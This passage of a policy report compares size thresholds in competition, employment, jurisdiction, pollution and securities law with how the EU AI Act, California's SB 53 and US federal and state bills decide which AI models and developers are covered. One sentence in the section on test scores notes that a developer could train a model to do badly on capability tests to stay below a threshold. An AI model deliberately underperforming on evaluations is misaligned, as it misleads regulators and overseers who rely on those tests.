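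Suppose a platform has 40 million users a month until the end of May 2028 and 52 million from June. In August it publishes its average for February to July, which is (4 × 40 + 2 × 52) / 6, or 44 million. The next figure, in February 2029, is 52 million. If the Commission designates the platform in April, the duties begin in August 2029, 14 months after the increase. The Commission could shorten this delay by asking for a newer figure, as the act allows.

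A platform loses the designation only after an uninterrupted year below the threshold, and its duties end four months after the Commission notifies it that the designation has been withdrawn. In May 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, on this basis. The one-year requirement prevents a platform from losing the designation because of a temporary dip below the threshold.

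Counting users can be difficult. Zalando, a German retailer, argued that only people exposed to products from outside sellers on its site should count as users of the platform. The EU's General Court rejected its challenge in September 2025, largely because Zalando could not separate those people from its other visitors. Companies therefore have a reason to keep records that support a lower count.

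The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) uses a longer look-back period. It regulates "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers, such as an app store. One test is whether a company's position is "entrenched and durable", and one good year is poor evidence of that. The act therefore presumes durability only if a service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years.

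The company must also pass a financial test, which the text in Prighter's *Gatekeepers* sets out. It needs either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last financial year alone. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, became a gatekeeper through its market value, and the General Court upheld the decision in July 2024.

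Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper, and the company has six months after designation to comply. The designation doesn't end automatically if the company later falls below the thresholds. The Commission reviews each gatekeeper at least every three years and can reconsider a designation earlier if the facts change substantially. In April 2025, 13 months after Meta asked, it removed Facebook Marketplace from the list because the service had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024.

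Requiring three years of evidence could leave a fast-growing company unregulated until its competitors had lost. Article 17 of the act partly avoids this by letting the European Union's Commission designate a company that will foreseeably gain an entrenched position in the near future. The Commission can then impose only some of the act's duties, and only those needed to stop the company from entrenching itself unfairly.

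### Counting weeks

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job discrimination by employers with at least 15 employees. A business meets this threshold if it has that many employees on every working day of at least 20 weeks in the current or preceding calendar year. Courts generally treat the year of the alleged discrimination as the "current" year.

The 20 weeks need not be consecutive. A hotel with 18 staff for 14 weeks each summer and eight for the rest of the year never qualifies. A business that has 15 employees from January to the end of May 2028 and then shrinks to ten qualifies for all of 2028 and 2029. The rule excludes employers whose staffing peaks only briefly, and it prevents others from escaping the law by dismissing people shortly before a dispute.

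Read literally, the test can also apply retroactively. A company that reaches its twentieth week in November counts as an employer for that whole calendar year, including for a dismissal in February. At the time of the dismissal, neither the company nor the employee could have known that the law applied.

The Supreme Court had to decide how to count part-time staff in *Walters v. Metropolitan Educational Enterprises* (1997). For most of 1990, Metropolitan had between 15 and 17 people on its payroll. Two of them worked part-time and usually had a weekday off, and there were only nine weeks in which the company was paying at least 15 people on every working day. Metropolitan argued that people counted only on days when they worked or received pay, which would have exempted it from the law.

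The Court unanimously chose the payroll method, under which a person counts as an employee on every working day between joining and leaving the company. This method fits the ordinary meaning of having an employee and is much easier to apply, since a court needs only each person's start and end dates. Under Metropolitan's method, the parties had spent months going through timesheets and other records.

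### Status fixed when a lawsuit starts

US federal courts can hear many disputes under state law if more than $75,000 is at stake and the two sides are citizens of different states, or one side is American and the other foreign. Lawyers call this diversity jurisdiction. Courts judge citizenship as it stood when the plaintiff filed the case. If the plaintiff moves to the defendant's state a week after filing, the case stays in federal court. This time-of-filing rule comes from judges, not from the statute, and the Supreme Court had adopted it by 1824.

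*Grupo Dataflux v. Atlas Global* (2004) tested the rule in the opposite direction. Atlas, a Texas partnership, sued Dataflux, a Mexican company. A partnership has the citizenship of all its partners, and two of Atlas's partners were Mexican, so there were foreigners on both sides and the court had no jurisdiction, but nobody noticed. The two partners left the partnership about a month before the trial, which lasted six days and ended with the jury awarding Atlas $750,000. Dataflux then objected that the court had lacked jurisdiction when the suit was filed.

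The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the change had come too late, so Atlas lost its verdict. Justice Scalia argued for the majority that a strict date saves courts from examining every later change in the parties. If some changes could cure a defect, litigants would argue in case after case about which ones did.

Justice Ginsburg's dissent pointed out that courts already allowed one kind of cure, letting a verdict stand when a party that destroys diversity leaves the case before judgment. She saw little practical difference between a party leaving the case and two partners leaving Atlas, and thought it wasteful to retry a case that the parties could now properly bring in federal court. The majority answered that Atlas had been a party throughout and had only changed its citizenship. Ginsburg has the better argument about waste in this case, but Scalia's point is stronger for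 a rule that thousands of litigants use, because most of them benefit from never having to argue about it.

Two later cases limit the lessons that can be drawn from the rule. In *Arbaugh v. Y & H Corp.* (2006), an employer lost a Title VII trial and then objected that it had fewer than 15 employees. The Supreme Court held that the objection was too late, because Title VII's employee count does not determine a court's jurisdiction. In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025), the Court held that a federal court can lose power over the remaining state claims when a plaintiff deletes every federal-law claim from her complaint. A change in the claims can therefore affect jurisdiction even when a change in the parties' circumstances does not.

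### "Once in, always in"

The Clean Air Act applies its strictest rules for hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and mercury, to "major sources". A plant is a major source if it emits, or has the potential to emit, at least 10 tons a year of one such pollutant or 25 tons of several combined.

Potential to emit is the most that a plant could release under its physical and operational design. Suppose a machine releases three pounds of a pollutant an hour and runs for 4,000 hours a year. It emits 6 tons a year, but it would emit 13.1 tons if it ran for all 8,760 hours, so the plant is a major source. The owner can lower the potential by accepting an enforceable limit. A permit that allows 6,000 hours a year lowers it to 9 tons. An informal plan to run the machine only on weekdays would not lower it.

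Under the EPA's 1995 policy, known as "once in, always in", a plant could use such limits to avoid major-source status only until the first date it had to comply with an emission standard. If it was still a major source on that date, it remained subject to the standard permanently, whatever its later emissions.

The EPA wanted to prevent plants from undoing their reductions. Suppose a standard makes a plant cut its emissions from 100 tons to 2. If the plant could then leave the category, it might accept a limit of 9.9 tons and let its emissions rise almost fivefold. The policy prevented this, but it also removed a reason to cut emissions further, because a plant that still emitted 12 tons after meeting the standard gained no legal relief by getting below 10.

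The EPA withdrew the policy in January 2018, reasoning that the act's definition of a major source has no cut-off date. It turned the withdrawal into a regulation in 2020. In 2024 it restored permanent status for certain plants that emit any of seven pollutants that persist and build up in the environment. Congress overturned that rule, and President Trump signed the resolution in June 2025. A plant can now leave the category at any time by bringing its potential emissions below the thresholds.

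### Exit rules for developers

A developer's revenue and spending rise and fall, as a share price or a platform's user numbers do, so the SEC's current design would work well for developers too. The table applies three exit rules to a hypothetical frontier developer that had never earned $500 million before 2028. The two-line rule keeps California's entry threshold and sets the exit line at 80% of it.

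| Year | Revenue in preceding year | SB 53: one line at $500 million | Enter above $500 million, leave below $400 million | Two years above to enter, two below to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $480 million | Not large | Not large | Not large |
| 2029 | $520 million | Large | Large | Not large |
| 2030 | $460 million | Not large | Large | Not large |
| 2031 | $510 million | Large | Large | Not large |
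| 2032 | $530 million | Large | Large | Large |
| 2033 | $390 million | Not large | Not large | Large |

Under SB 53, the developer's status changes four times in five years. The other two rules are more stable, but the two-year rule delays the heavier duties until 2032. A lower exit line is better for a safety law because it adds no delay when a company grows. The company has to do some extra compliance work in 2030, but it already has a safety framework by then.

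The FRONTIER bill checks size every month, so the Digital Services Act's exit rule would suit it better. Under that rule, a developer would stop being large only after its size had been below the threshold at 12 monthly checks in a row. A company that qualified on 1 June and fell below the threshold on 1 August would still be large when its total recovered in September, so nobody would have to decide whether it should get a new grace period.

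The comparison with platforms fails in one respect, because a platform that loses half its users can usually do less harm, but a developer that loses half its revenue may still have every model it trained. The developer's duty to protect those models should therefore not end when it no longer counts as large.

The three-year test in the Digital Markets Act would be a poor way to decide when a developer becomes large, because a company can train a dangerous model in its first year, whereas durable market power takes years to demonstrate. The fast-growing developer whose annual revenue first passed $500 million in 2029 becomes large in California on 1 January 2030. If it had to exceed the threshold in three consecutive years, it would not become large until 1 January 2032.

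The act's alternative financial test, market value, is more useful because it would identify a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing. Both American size tests miss such a company. Most of these companies have no share price, so the law would have to use a fair estimate of their value, for example from the latest funding round. Such estimates are less reliable than a daily price and may be a year old, but they would still be better evidence of a company's resources than zero revenue.

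US securities law also deals with this problem, by setting a time limit. An "emerging growth company" has lighter duties, but under the SEC's definition it loses that status no later than the last day of the financial year after the fifth anniversary of its first registered share sale. It can lose the status earlier if, for example, its annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion. A frontier-model law could similarly exempt a small developer for a fixed number of years after its first large training run. The laboratory with no product would eventually have to produce a safety framework, however little it earned. Five years seems too long for AI, and a year or two would be more defensible.

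Some of the SEC's wording would also fill the gaps in how the FRONTIER bill and SB 53 define affiliates. The SEC's rule covers direct and indirect control and defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. It also defines a "predecessor" as a business whose operations and assets another company has largely acquired. A similar definition would let an AI law carry a seller's history over to the buyer. This matters because any test based on a company's own history starts again when somebody creates a new company, as Georgiev's objection about GE Vernova shows.

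A gap like the SEC's between the measurement date and the status date would also give developers time to prepare. California could measure revenue over the 12 months to 30 June and apply the result from 1 January, which would give every developer six months to finish its accounts and write a framework. However, the law would overlook revenue from the second half of the year, which would be most of the year's revenue for a company growing 15% a month. A 90-day grace period, as in the federal bill, would delay the duties for less time.

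### Running totals and single events

A finished model's cumulative compute never falls, so an exit line would never apply. Averaging would be harmful because it would delay the date on which a model crosses the threshold. A steady 100-day training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations passes the American threshold on day 67. If the law used the average of the running total over the preceding 180 days, the model would reach the threshold on day 170, ten weeks after training had finished. The developer could release it in the meantime without the duties that apply to frontier models.

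Other model quantities do fluctuate. The number of people using a model can fall, and the AI Act lists registered business users among the criteria for designating a systemic-risk model without giving a period for counting them. A six-month average would suit that criterion. Test scores also vary by chance. If a model can solve half of all tasks of a certain kind, its score on a random sample of 400 has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. With a threshold at 50%, repeated tests would put the same model above and below the line about equally often. A separate exit threshold at 40% would keep the model's status from switching back and forth, although a developer could still lower the score by training the model to do badly.

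Title VII's 20-week count does not work for training compute because a short burst of work can have a permanent result. A company that rents 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six weeks at 40% utilisation performs 1.4 × 10^26 operations. That is enough for a frontier model, but six weeks is far short of 20. Weekly counts would work better for continuing activities, such as running many AI agents internally, where legislators may want to exclude brief trials.

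The payroll method from *Walters* transfers better to AI laws than the 20-week test. Counting the chips a company has under contract is easier than finding out which ones were working each day, just as two employment dates are easier to check than a year of timesheets. But the contract count is less accurate, since a company may use its chips to serve customers rather than to train models. The count could therefore trigger a report or an inspection, but a model's legal status should depend on the operations used to train it.

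Fixing a model's status at release, as the time-of-filing rule fixes jurisdiction, would give developers complete certainty but would be easy to exploit. A developer could release a model at 9 × 10^25 operations and then train it to 3 × 10^26 without it ever becoming a frontier model. Courts can ignore a litigant's change of address because the dispute stays the same, but more training changes the model. It is more like *Royal Canin*, where the plaintiff changed the content of her case and the court had to look at the new version.

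A fixed date suits facts that later events should not be able to change. For this reason, California's vetoed SB 1047 used the price of computing at the start of training. The same reasoning supports fixing the original model's compute for the EU's one-third test as of the date a downstream modifier copies the weights.

Permanent status is less controversial for compute than it was for pollution. The best objection to the EPA's policy was that it discouraged plants from cutting their emissions further. A developer cannot reduce the compute it has already used, so permanent status removes no such incentive. It could still impose pointless duties on a developer that has deleted every copy of a model. The law should allow an exit in that case, although a developer that has published the weights could never show that no copies remain.

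The EPA's experience is more relevant to companies, because a company can shrink. SB 53 already gives permanent status to any developer that "has trained" a frontier model, but that status carries only the lighter duties. Making large-developer status permanent as well would burden companies that stopped frontier work years earlier.

### Potential emissions and planned compute

Potential to emit resembles planned compute because both allow duties to begin before the harm. A regulator doesn't have to wait for a plant to release 10 tons of benzene, and under the AI Act a provider must give notice once it knows that its model will cross the threshold. But potential to emit depends on what the equipment could do, whereas planned compute depends on what the developer intends.

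A closer equivalent would be the capacity of a company's chips, which Executive Order 14110 used when it required companies to report large computing clusters. But a capacity threshold for strict duties would cover far too many companies. About 8,000 H100 chips can perform 10^26 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, as can about 3,200 at peak speed, which is closer to how the EPA treats machinery. Many owners of that many chips rent them out or use them to run finished models, and do not intend to train a frontier model.

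The enforceable limit is the more valuable idea. If a company books chips for a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP with an option to extend it to 1.2 × 10^25, whether it must notify the Commission under the current guidelines depends on how likely the extension is, which outsiders can't easily judge. An approach based on potential would count the larger figure unless the company made a binding commitment to stop below 10^25. The company could still change its mind, but it would have to notify the Commission before using the extra compute.

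This would need safeguards that pollution law can partly do without. A plant's machinery physically limits its emissions, and installing more takes months, whereas a developer can rent additional chips within days. A yearly limit also wouldn't work for a model. A developer that adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP to the same model every year passes the EU threshold in the second year, whereas a plant that emits 9 tons every year never becomes a major source. The limit would have to cover the model's total compute, including any later training, and the developer would need records from its chip suppliers to prove that it had stayed within the limit.

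Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can impose on a foreseeable gatekeeper only the duties that are needed early, because the forecast may be wrong. This suggests that for a planned model, the only duties at this stage should be to give notice and protect the weights.

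## What happens to existing models when a law begins or a threshold moves?

A model's legal status can change even if the model and its developer do not. A legislature may pass a law that covers models already on sale, or a regulator may move a threshold so that an existing model falls on the other side of it. The EU AI Act has a rule for models that were on the market when its duties began, but none for models affected by a change of threshold. The federal FRONTIER bill specifies how a higher threshold takes effect, but has no rule for models trained before the bill becomes law.

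### Models already on the EU market

Grandfathering means exempting what existed before a rule took effect, or giving it more time to comply. For example, *Article 111, EU AI Act* gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

Whether a model gets extra time to comply depends on when it reached the EU market, not when its developer trained it. A model trained in the spring of 2025 but released that September gets no extra time. Regulators can check release dates easily because they are public. But the rule also gave developers a reason to rush, since releasing a model on 2 August 2025 instead of the day before meant losing two years to comply.

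Fines also start on different dates. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to its announcement, reproduced in SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says the duties for existing models are enforceable from August 2027.

| First placed on the EU market | Duties apply from | Commission can enforce them from |
|---|---|---|
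| Before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | Release | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 or later | Release | Release |

Article 111 treats high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, differently. Before the 2026 amendments, a system already in use before 2 August 2026 came under the Act only if its design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changed. A private company could therefore sell an unchanged system indefinitely without complying, which gave the company a reason not to improve it.

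*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines, warned that compute thresholds could have a similar effect, because developers might avoid small safety modifications to keep a model's total compute below the threshold. The fixed deadline for general-purpose models weakens this incentive, because a provider gains nothing after August 2027 by leaving a model unchanged.

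### Updates to an older model

Suppose a company released a model in June 2025 that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and keeps improving it through reinforcement learning. The Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so the updated versions would keep the August 2027 deadline even if the company used another 8 × 10^25 FLOP, tripling the total. Only a new large pre-training run would clearly produce a new model, and the duties for that model would apply from its release.

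Treating all versions as one model therefore lets the provider postpone its duties. The Commission's draft guidelines might have prevented this. According to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the draft said that a provider's own modification created a "distinct model" if it exceeded a compute threshold, and otherwise just a "model version". The final guidelines apply a compute test only to modifications by other companies.

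A downstream modifier can therefore have duties before the original developer does. If another company modifies the June 2025 model in 2026 using 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than a third of the original compute, that company becomes the provider of a new model and has to comply immediately. It may need documentation from the original developer, which doesn't have to supply any until August 2027.

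An older model can also cross the systemic-risk threshold before the deadline. Suppose a model had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP by June 2025 and an update in early 2027 raises the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Article 111 postpones "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without exception, so the provider could argue that even the two-week notice can wait until August. The Commission might well disagree, but the wording favours the provider. These gaps will be short-lived because the extra time ends for every older model on the same day.

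### Models trained before the American laws

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 111, so it covered models from earlier years as soon as it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act's definitions, which the California Department of Technology quotes in its request for public comments, cover any foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and any developer that "has trained" one, with no cut-off date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate that two publicly available models were already above 10^26 operations in April 2025.

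The act doesn't penalise anything a company did before 2026, but it does attach new duties to old models. A developer must report critical safety incidents involving them, and a large developer's safety framework has to cover them. A developer needs a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, so a model released before 2026 needs no report unless its developer substantially modifies it. A model trained in 2025 but first released in 2026 probably counts as new.

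New York and Illinois will probably treat older models much the same way from 1 January 2027. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes the Illinois transparency requirements as matching those in California and New York. New York's amending bill also copies California's definition of a frontier developer.

The engrossed Illinois text covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. Because it says "trains" and not "has trained", a company that trained one in 2025 and has since stopped could argue that the law doesn't apply to it, even though it still sells the model. A court might answer that "trains" describes the kind of company, not what it is doing at the moment.

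The table shows how each text applies to a model that a large developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, released in the EU and the United States in April 2025, and still sells unchanged. The New York and Illinois rows are based on the bills described earlier, which may differ from the final statutes.

| Text | Extra time for older models | Duties for this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Until 2 August 2027 | All systemic-risk duties from that date |
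| California | None | Incident reports and safety framework since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | None in the definitions | Disclosure statement needed to keep operating it from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | None in the definitions | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; safety framework from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER bill | None, apart from the general start date | Safety framework no earlier than a year after enactment |

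California's approach is better for duties about future events, such as reporting incidents. An incident involving a two-year-old model can do as much harm as one involving a new model, so a developer should have to report both. The EU's extra time is easier to defend for documentation, since a provider may not have kept full records of the data it used before the law required it to.

### Three ways to update a threshold

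Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold through a delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council of national governments have three months to object and can extend the period by another three. Kumar and Manning point out that the threshold can move in either direction.

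The AI Act doesn't specify what happens to models whose training compute falls between the old threshold and the new one. If the threshold rose to 10^26, a model at 5 × 10^25 would lose the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. It would still be a systemic-risk model if it had those capabilities, but the Commission would need evidence beyond the compute total. If the threshold fell to 5 × 10^24, a model at 8 × 10^24 would meet the condition as soon as the change took effect, and its provider would have at most two weeks to notify the Commission. A delegated act should therefore include its own transitional dates.

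California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, in a yearly report. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date for these reports. If the legislature acted on the first report during its 2027 session, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the yearly review exists because the act was meant for well-resourced companies at the frontier, but more models will pass a fixed threshold as computing improves and investment continues. The California Department of Technology must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes. A federal threshold could therefore change California's even if Congress left the state law in force.

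California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have fixed the compute threshold at 10^26 until 1 January 2027, after which the state's Government Operations Agency would have set it by regulation. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the agency would also have had to update the definition containing the threshold every year. If the agency missed the first deadline, the old definition would have stayed in force until it acted.

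The agency would have had little room to lower the compute threshold, because a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, adjusted for inflation. At a hypothetical $2.00 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% utilisation, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so setting the threshold below that would have added no models trained at that price. At $1.00 an hour, the cost test would have excluded every model trained with less than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, whatever threshold the agency chose.

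Even a small reduction in the threshold would have caused problems for developers of existing models. Training a model in 2026 with 8 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $112 million at $2.00 an hour. If the agency had set the threshold at 7.5 × 10^25 for 2027, that model would have become a covered model after its training, too late for its developer to carry out the security measures that the bill required before training.

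### A federal threshold that can only rise

Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

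This restriction protects companies below the thresholds, because only their own growth or a new act of Congress could bring them under the stricter duties. But it fits badly with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary would have to choose the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

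Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 2028 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2029 and 1.7 × 10^25 in 2030. Even if the Under Secretary concluded that models with this ability were dangerous, he or she could have no power to bring the later models under the bill.

An increase would take effect at least 180 days after the government published the final regulation, and it would apply only to obligations arising on or after its effective date. Suppose the Under Secretary publishes an increase to 3 × 10^26 on 1 March 2029, and it takes effect on 28 August, the earliest possible date. A developer whose only frontier model took 2 × 10^26 operations releases that model on 1 August and discovers a critical safety incident on 20 August. It owes a transparency report for the release and an incident report, even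 if the deadline for the incident report falls in September. If it discovers another incident on 10 September, it owes no report for that one, because the model is no longer a frontier model.

The developer also stops being a frontier developer on 28 August, because its only frontier model no longer qualifies as one. This happens even though the bill defines a frontier developer as a company that "has trained" a frontier model, which makes the status look permanent.

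It is harder to tell when a continuing duty arises. Before August, a large developer had to comply with its published framework, including the parts about protecting model weights. The developer could argue that this duty arises anew each day and so ends on 28 August. The bill's penalties support that reading because they count each day of a violation separately. A regulator could answer that the duty arose when the developer first had to publish the framework. Congress should settle the question by keeping the security duties for any model that was a frontier model before the change.

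### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

Lawmakers deciding whether to move a threshold need to estimate how many models it will cover if they don't. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models above several compute levels through 2028. They started with the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate combines a past growth rate of 6.3-fold with another analyst's forecast of 3.4-fold, which they gave three times as much weight.

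They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided it among models of different sizes, following a pattern in data from 2017 to 2023 in which models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total. The largest model's share of each year's training compute varied between about 5% and 50%. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values to produce a range of outcomes.

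| End of year | Median above 10^25 FLOP | Median above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

The 90% interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Based on the medians, the number of new models above 10^25 also rises each year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023 and found that every actual count fell within the 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence that the forecast's intervals are reliable, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. The database also contains only notable models, so it probably misses some, especially smaller ones.

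These are counts of released models, and regulators may have to supervise a different number. Some of the models may never be available in the EU or the United States, while companies that modify other developers' models could add to the total. Developers may also need less compute to build capable models than the forecast assumed. Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with that possibility, but one company's releases are too few to show that the forecast is wrong.

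### A threshold tied to the largest model

A fixed number is not the only option. Kumar and Manning also consider "frontier-connected" thresholds, which depend on the largest training run to date. In one version, a threshold covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. If M is the largest run's compute and C is the compute of the model in question, the model is covered when

C ≥ M / 10

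They expect this threshold to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a steady number, though the 90% interval for 2028 is wide, from 7 to 35. It is fairer to compare 15 with the 48 new models that the medians imply for 2028. Comparing it with 165 exaggerates the difference, because 165 counts all models released by the end of that year.

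If a law keeps applying the test after release, a model can lose its status under that law without changing. Kumar and Manning put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table starts with Gemini Ultra as the largest training run, then adds three larger hypothetical runs.

| Largest run to date | Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini Ultra |
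|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered |
| 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |

If the largest training run grows four- to fivefold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning cite for frontier models, even the world's largest model drops below the threshold after 17 to 20 months. Many customers may still be using it then.

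Whether an older model should lose its covered status depends on why the law covered it. If the law covers the newest models because nobody yet understands them, older ones need less attention as people gain experience with them. If the concern is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the release of a larger model doesn't make the older one any safer. Kumar and Manning likewise say the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier.

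A relative threshold is also hard for developers to apply, because companies often keep their training compute secret. A developer planning a run can't know whether a competitor will finish a much larger one first. One unusually large run could also exempt almost everyone else. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a competitor's new model at 4 × 10^26 would fall below it.

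Kumar and Manning's example avoids some of these problems. A regulator would identify the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period and apply the resulting threshold to every model trained during that period. Developers would know the threshold in advance if the regulator published it. The law could then let each model keep the status it received in its own period, so later training runs by other companies wouldn't affect it.

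### Should the threshold be 10^25 or 10^26?

People who want to raise the EU's threshold and people who want a lower one in the United States both cite technical progress. As computing budgets grow, more models pass any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to regulate only the most advanced models. But more efficient training also lets developers reach a given ability with less compute. If the aim is to cover every model with that ability, that is a reason to lower the threshold.

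*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 is too blunt and covers models less capable than the legislators intended. It also proposes letting providers use capability tests as an alternative to compute. The submission asked the Commission to act before August 2025, but Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

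By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, raising the threshold at the end of 2026 would cut the number of released models above it from 77 to 24. Raising it at the end of 2028 would cut the number from 165 to 81. A single increase would therefore keep the number down only temporarily, since more models would be above the higher threshold by the end of 2028 than above the lower one at the end of 2026.

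Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes the lower figure for the United States. It would cover developers of models that require more than 10^25 FLOP if the developers also have more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic says this scope reflects the current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, but that the amount may fall and a capability threshold may then make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

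In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Anthropic had shared a draft bill based on the framework. The bill would override certain state laws, including some in California. If McCandlish is right, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 are below California's threshold. The bill would therefore probably bring many of Anthropic's models under federal rules if it kept the framework's threshold.

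David Sacks, President Trump's former AI and crypto adviser, objected in a post on X on 17 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups.

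Kumar and Manning's forecast supports his point about compute, since a threshold that 165 models may have passed by 2028 doesn't identify only the frontier. But the framework also has a financial test, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) concludes that the framework's rules would apply only to the largest developers. A company with $60 million in AI revenue that spends $500 million a year on AI would be exempt, however much compute it used. Under the FRONTIER bill's 36-month totals, the same company would count as large once it had a frontier model and two years of revenue and spending at those levels.

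Anthropic's test would still cover some companies that Sacks might call start-ups. A laboratory that has no product but spends $1.3 billion a year would qualify on spending alone, while neither California's revenue test nor the FRONTIER bill would cover it.

Sacks's word "eventually" is a fair warning about the spending test, because the framework adjusts the $500 million revenue figure for inflation but doesn't expressly adjust the $1 billion spending figure. Rising costs could gradually bring in more companies, though annual review could correct that. His objection would be much stronger if Congress adopted the 10^25 threshold without the financial test. The draft is also still a private document and may change. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs responding to four criticisms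 of the draft, none of which concerns the compute threshold.
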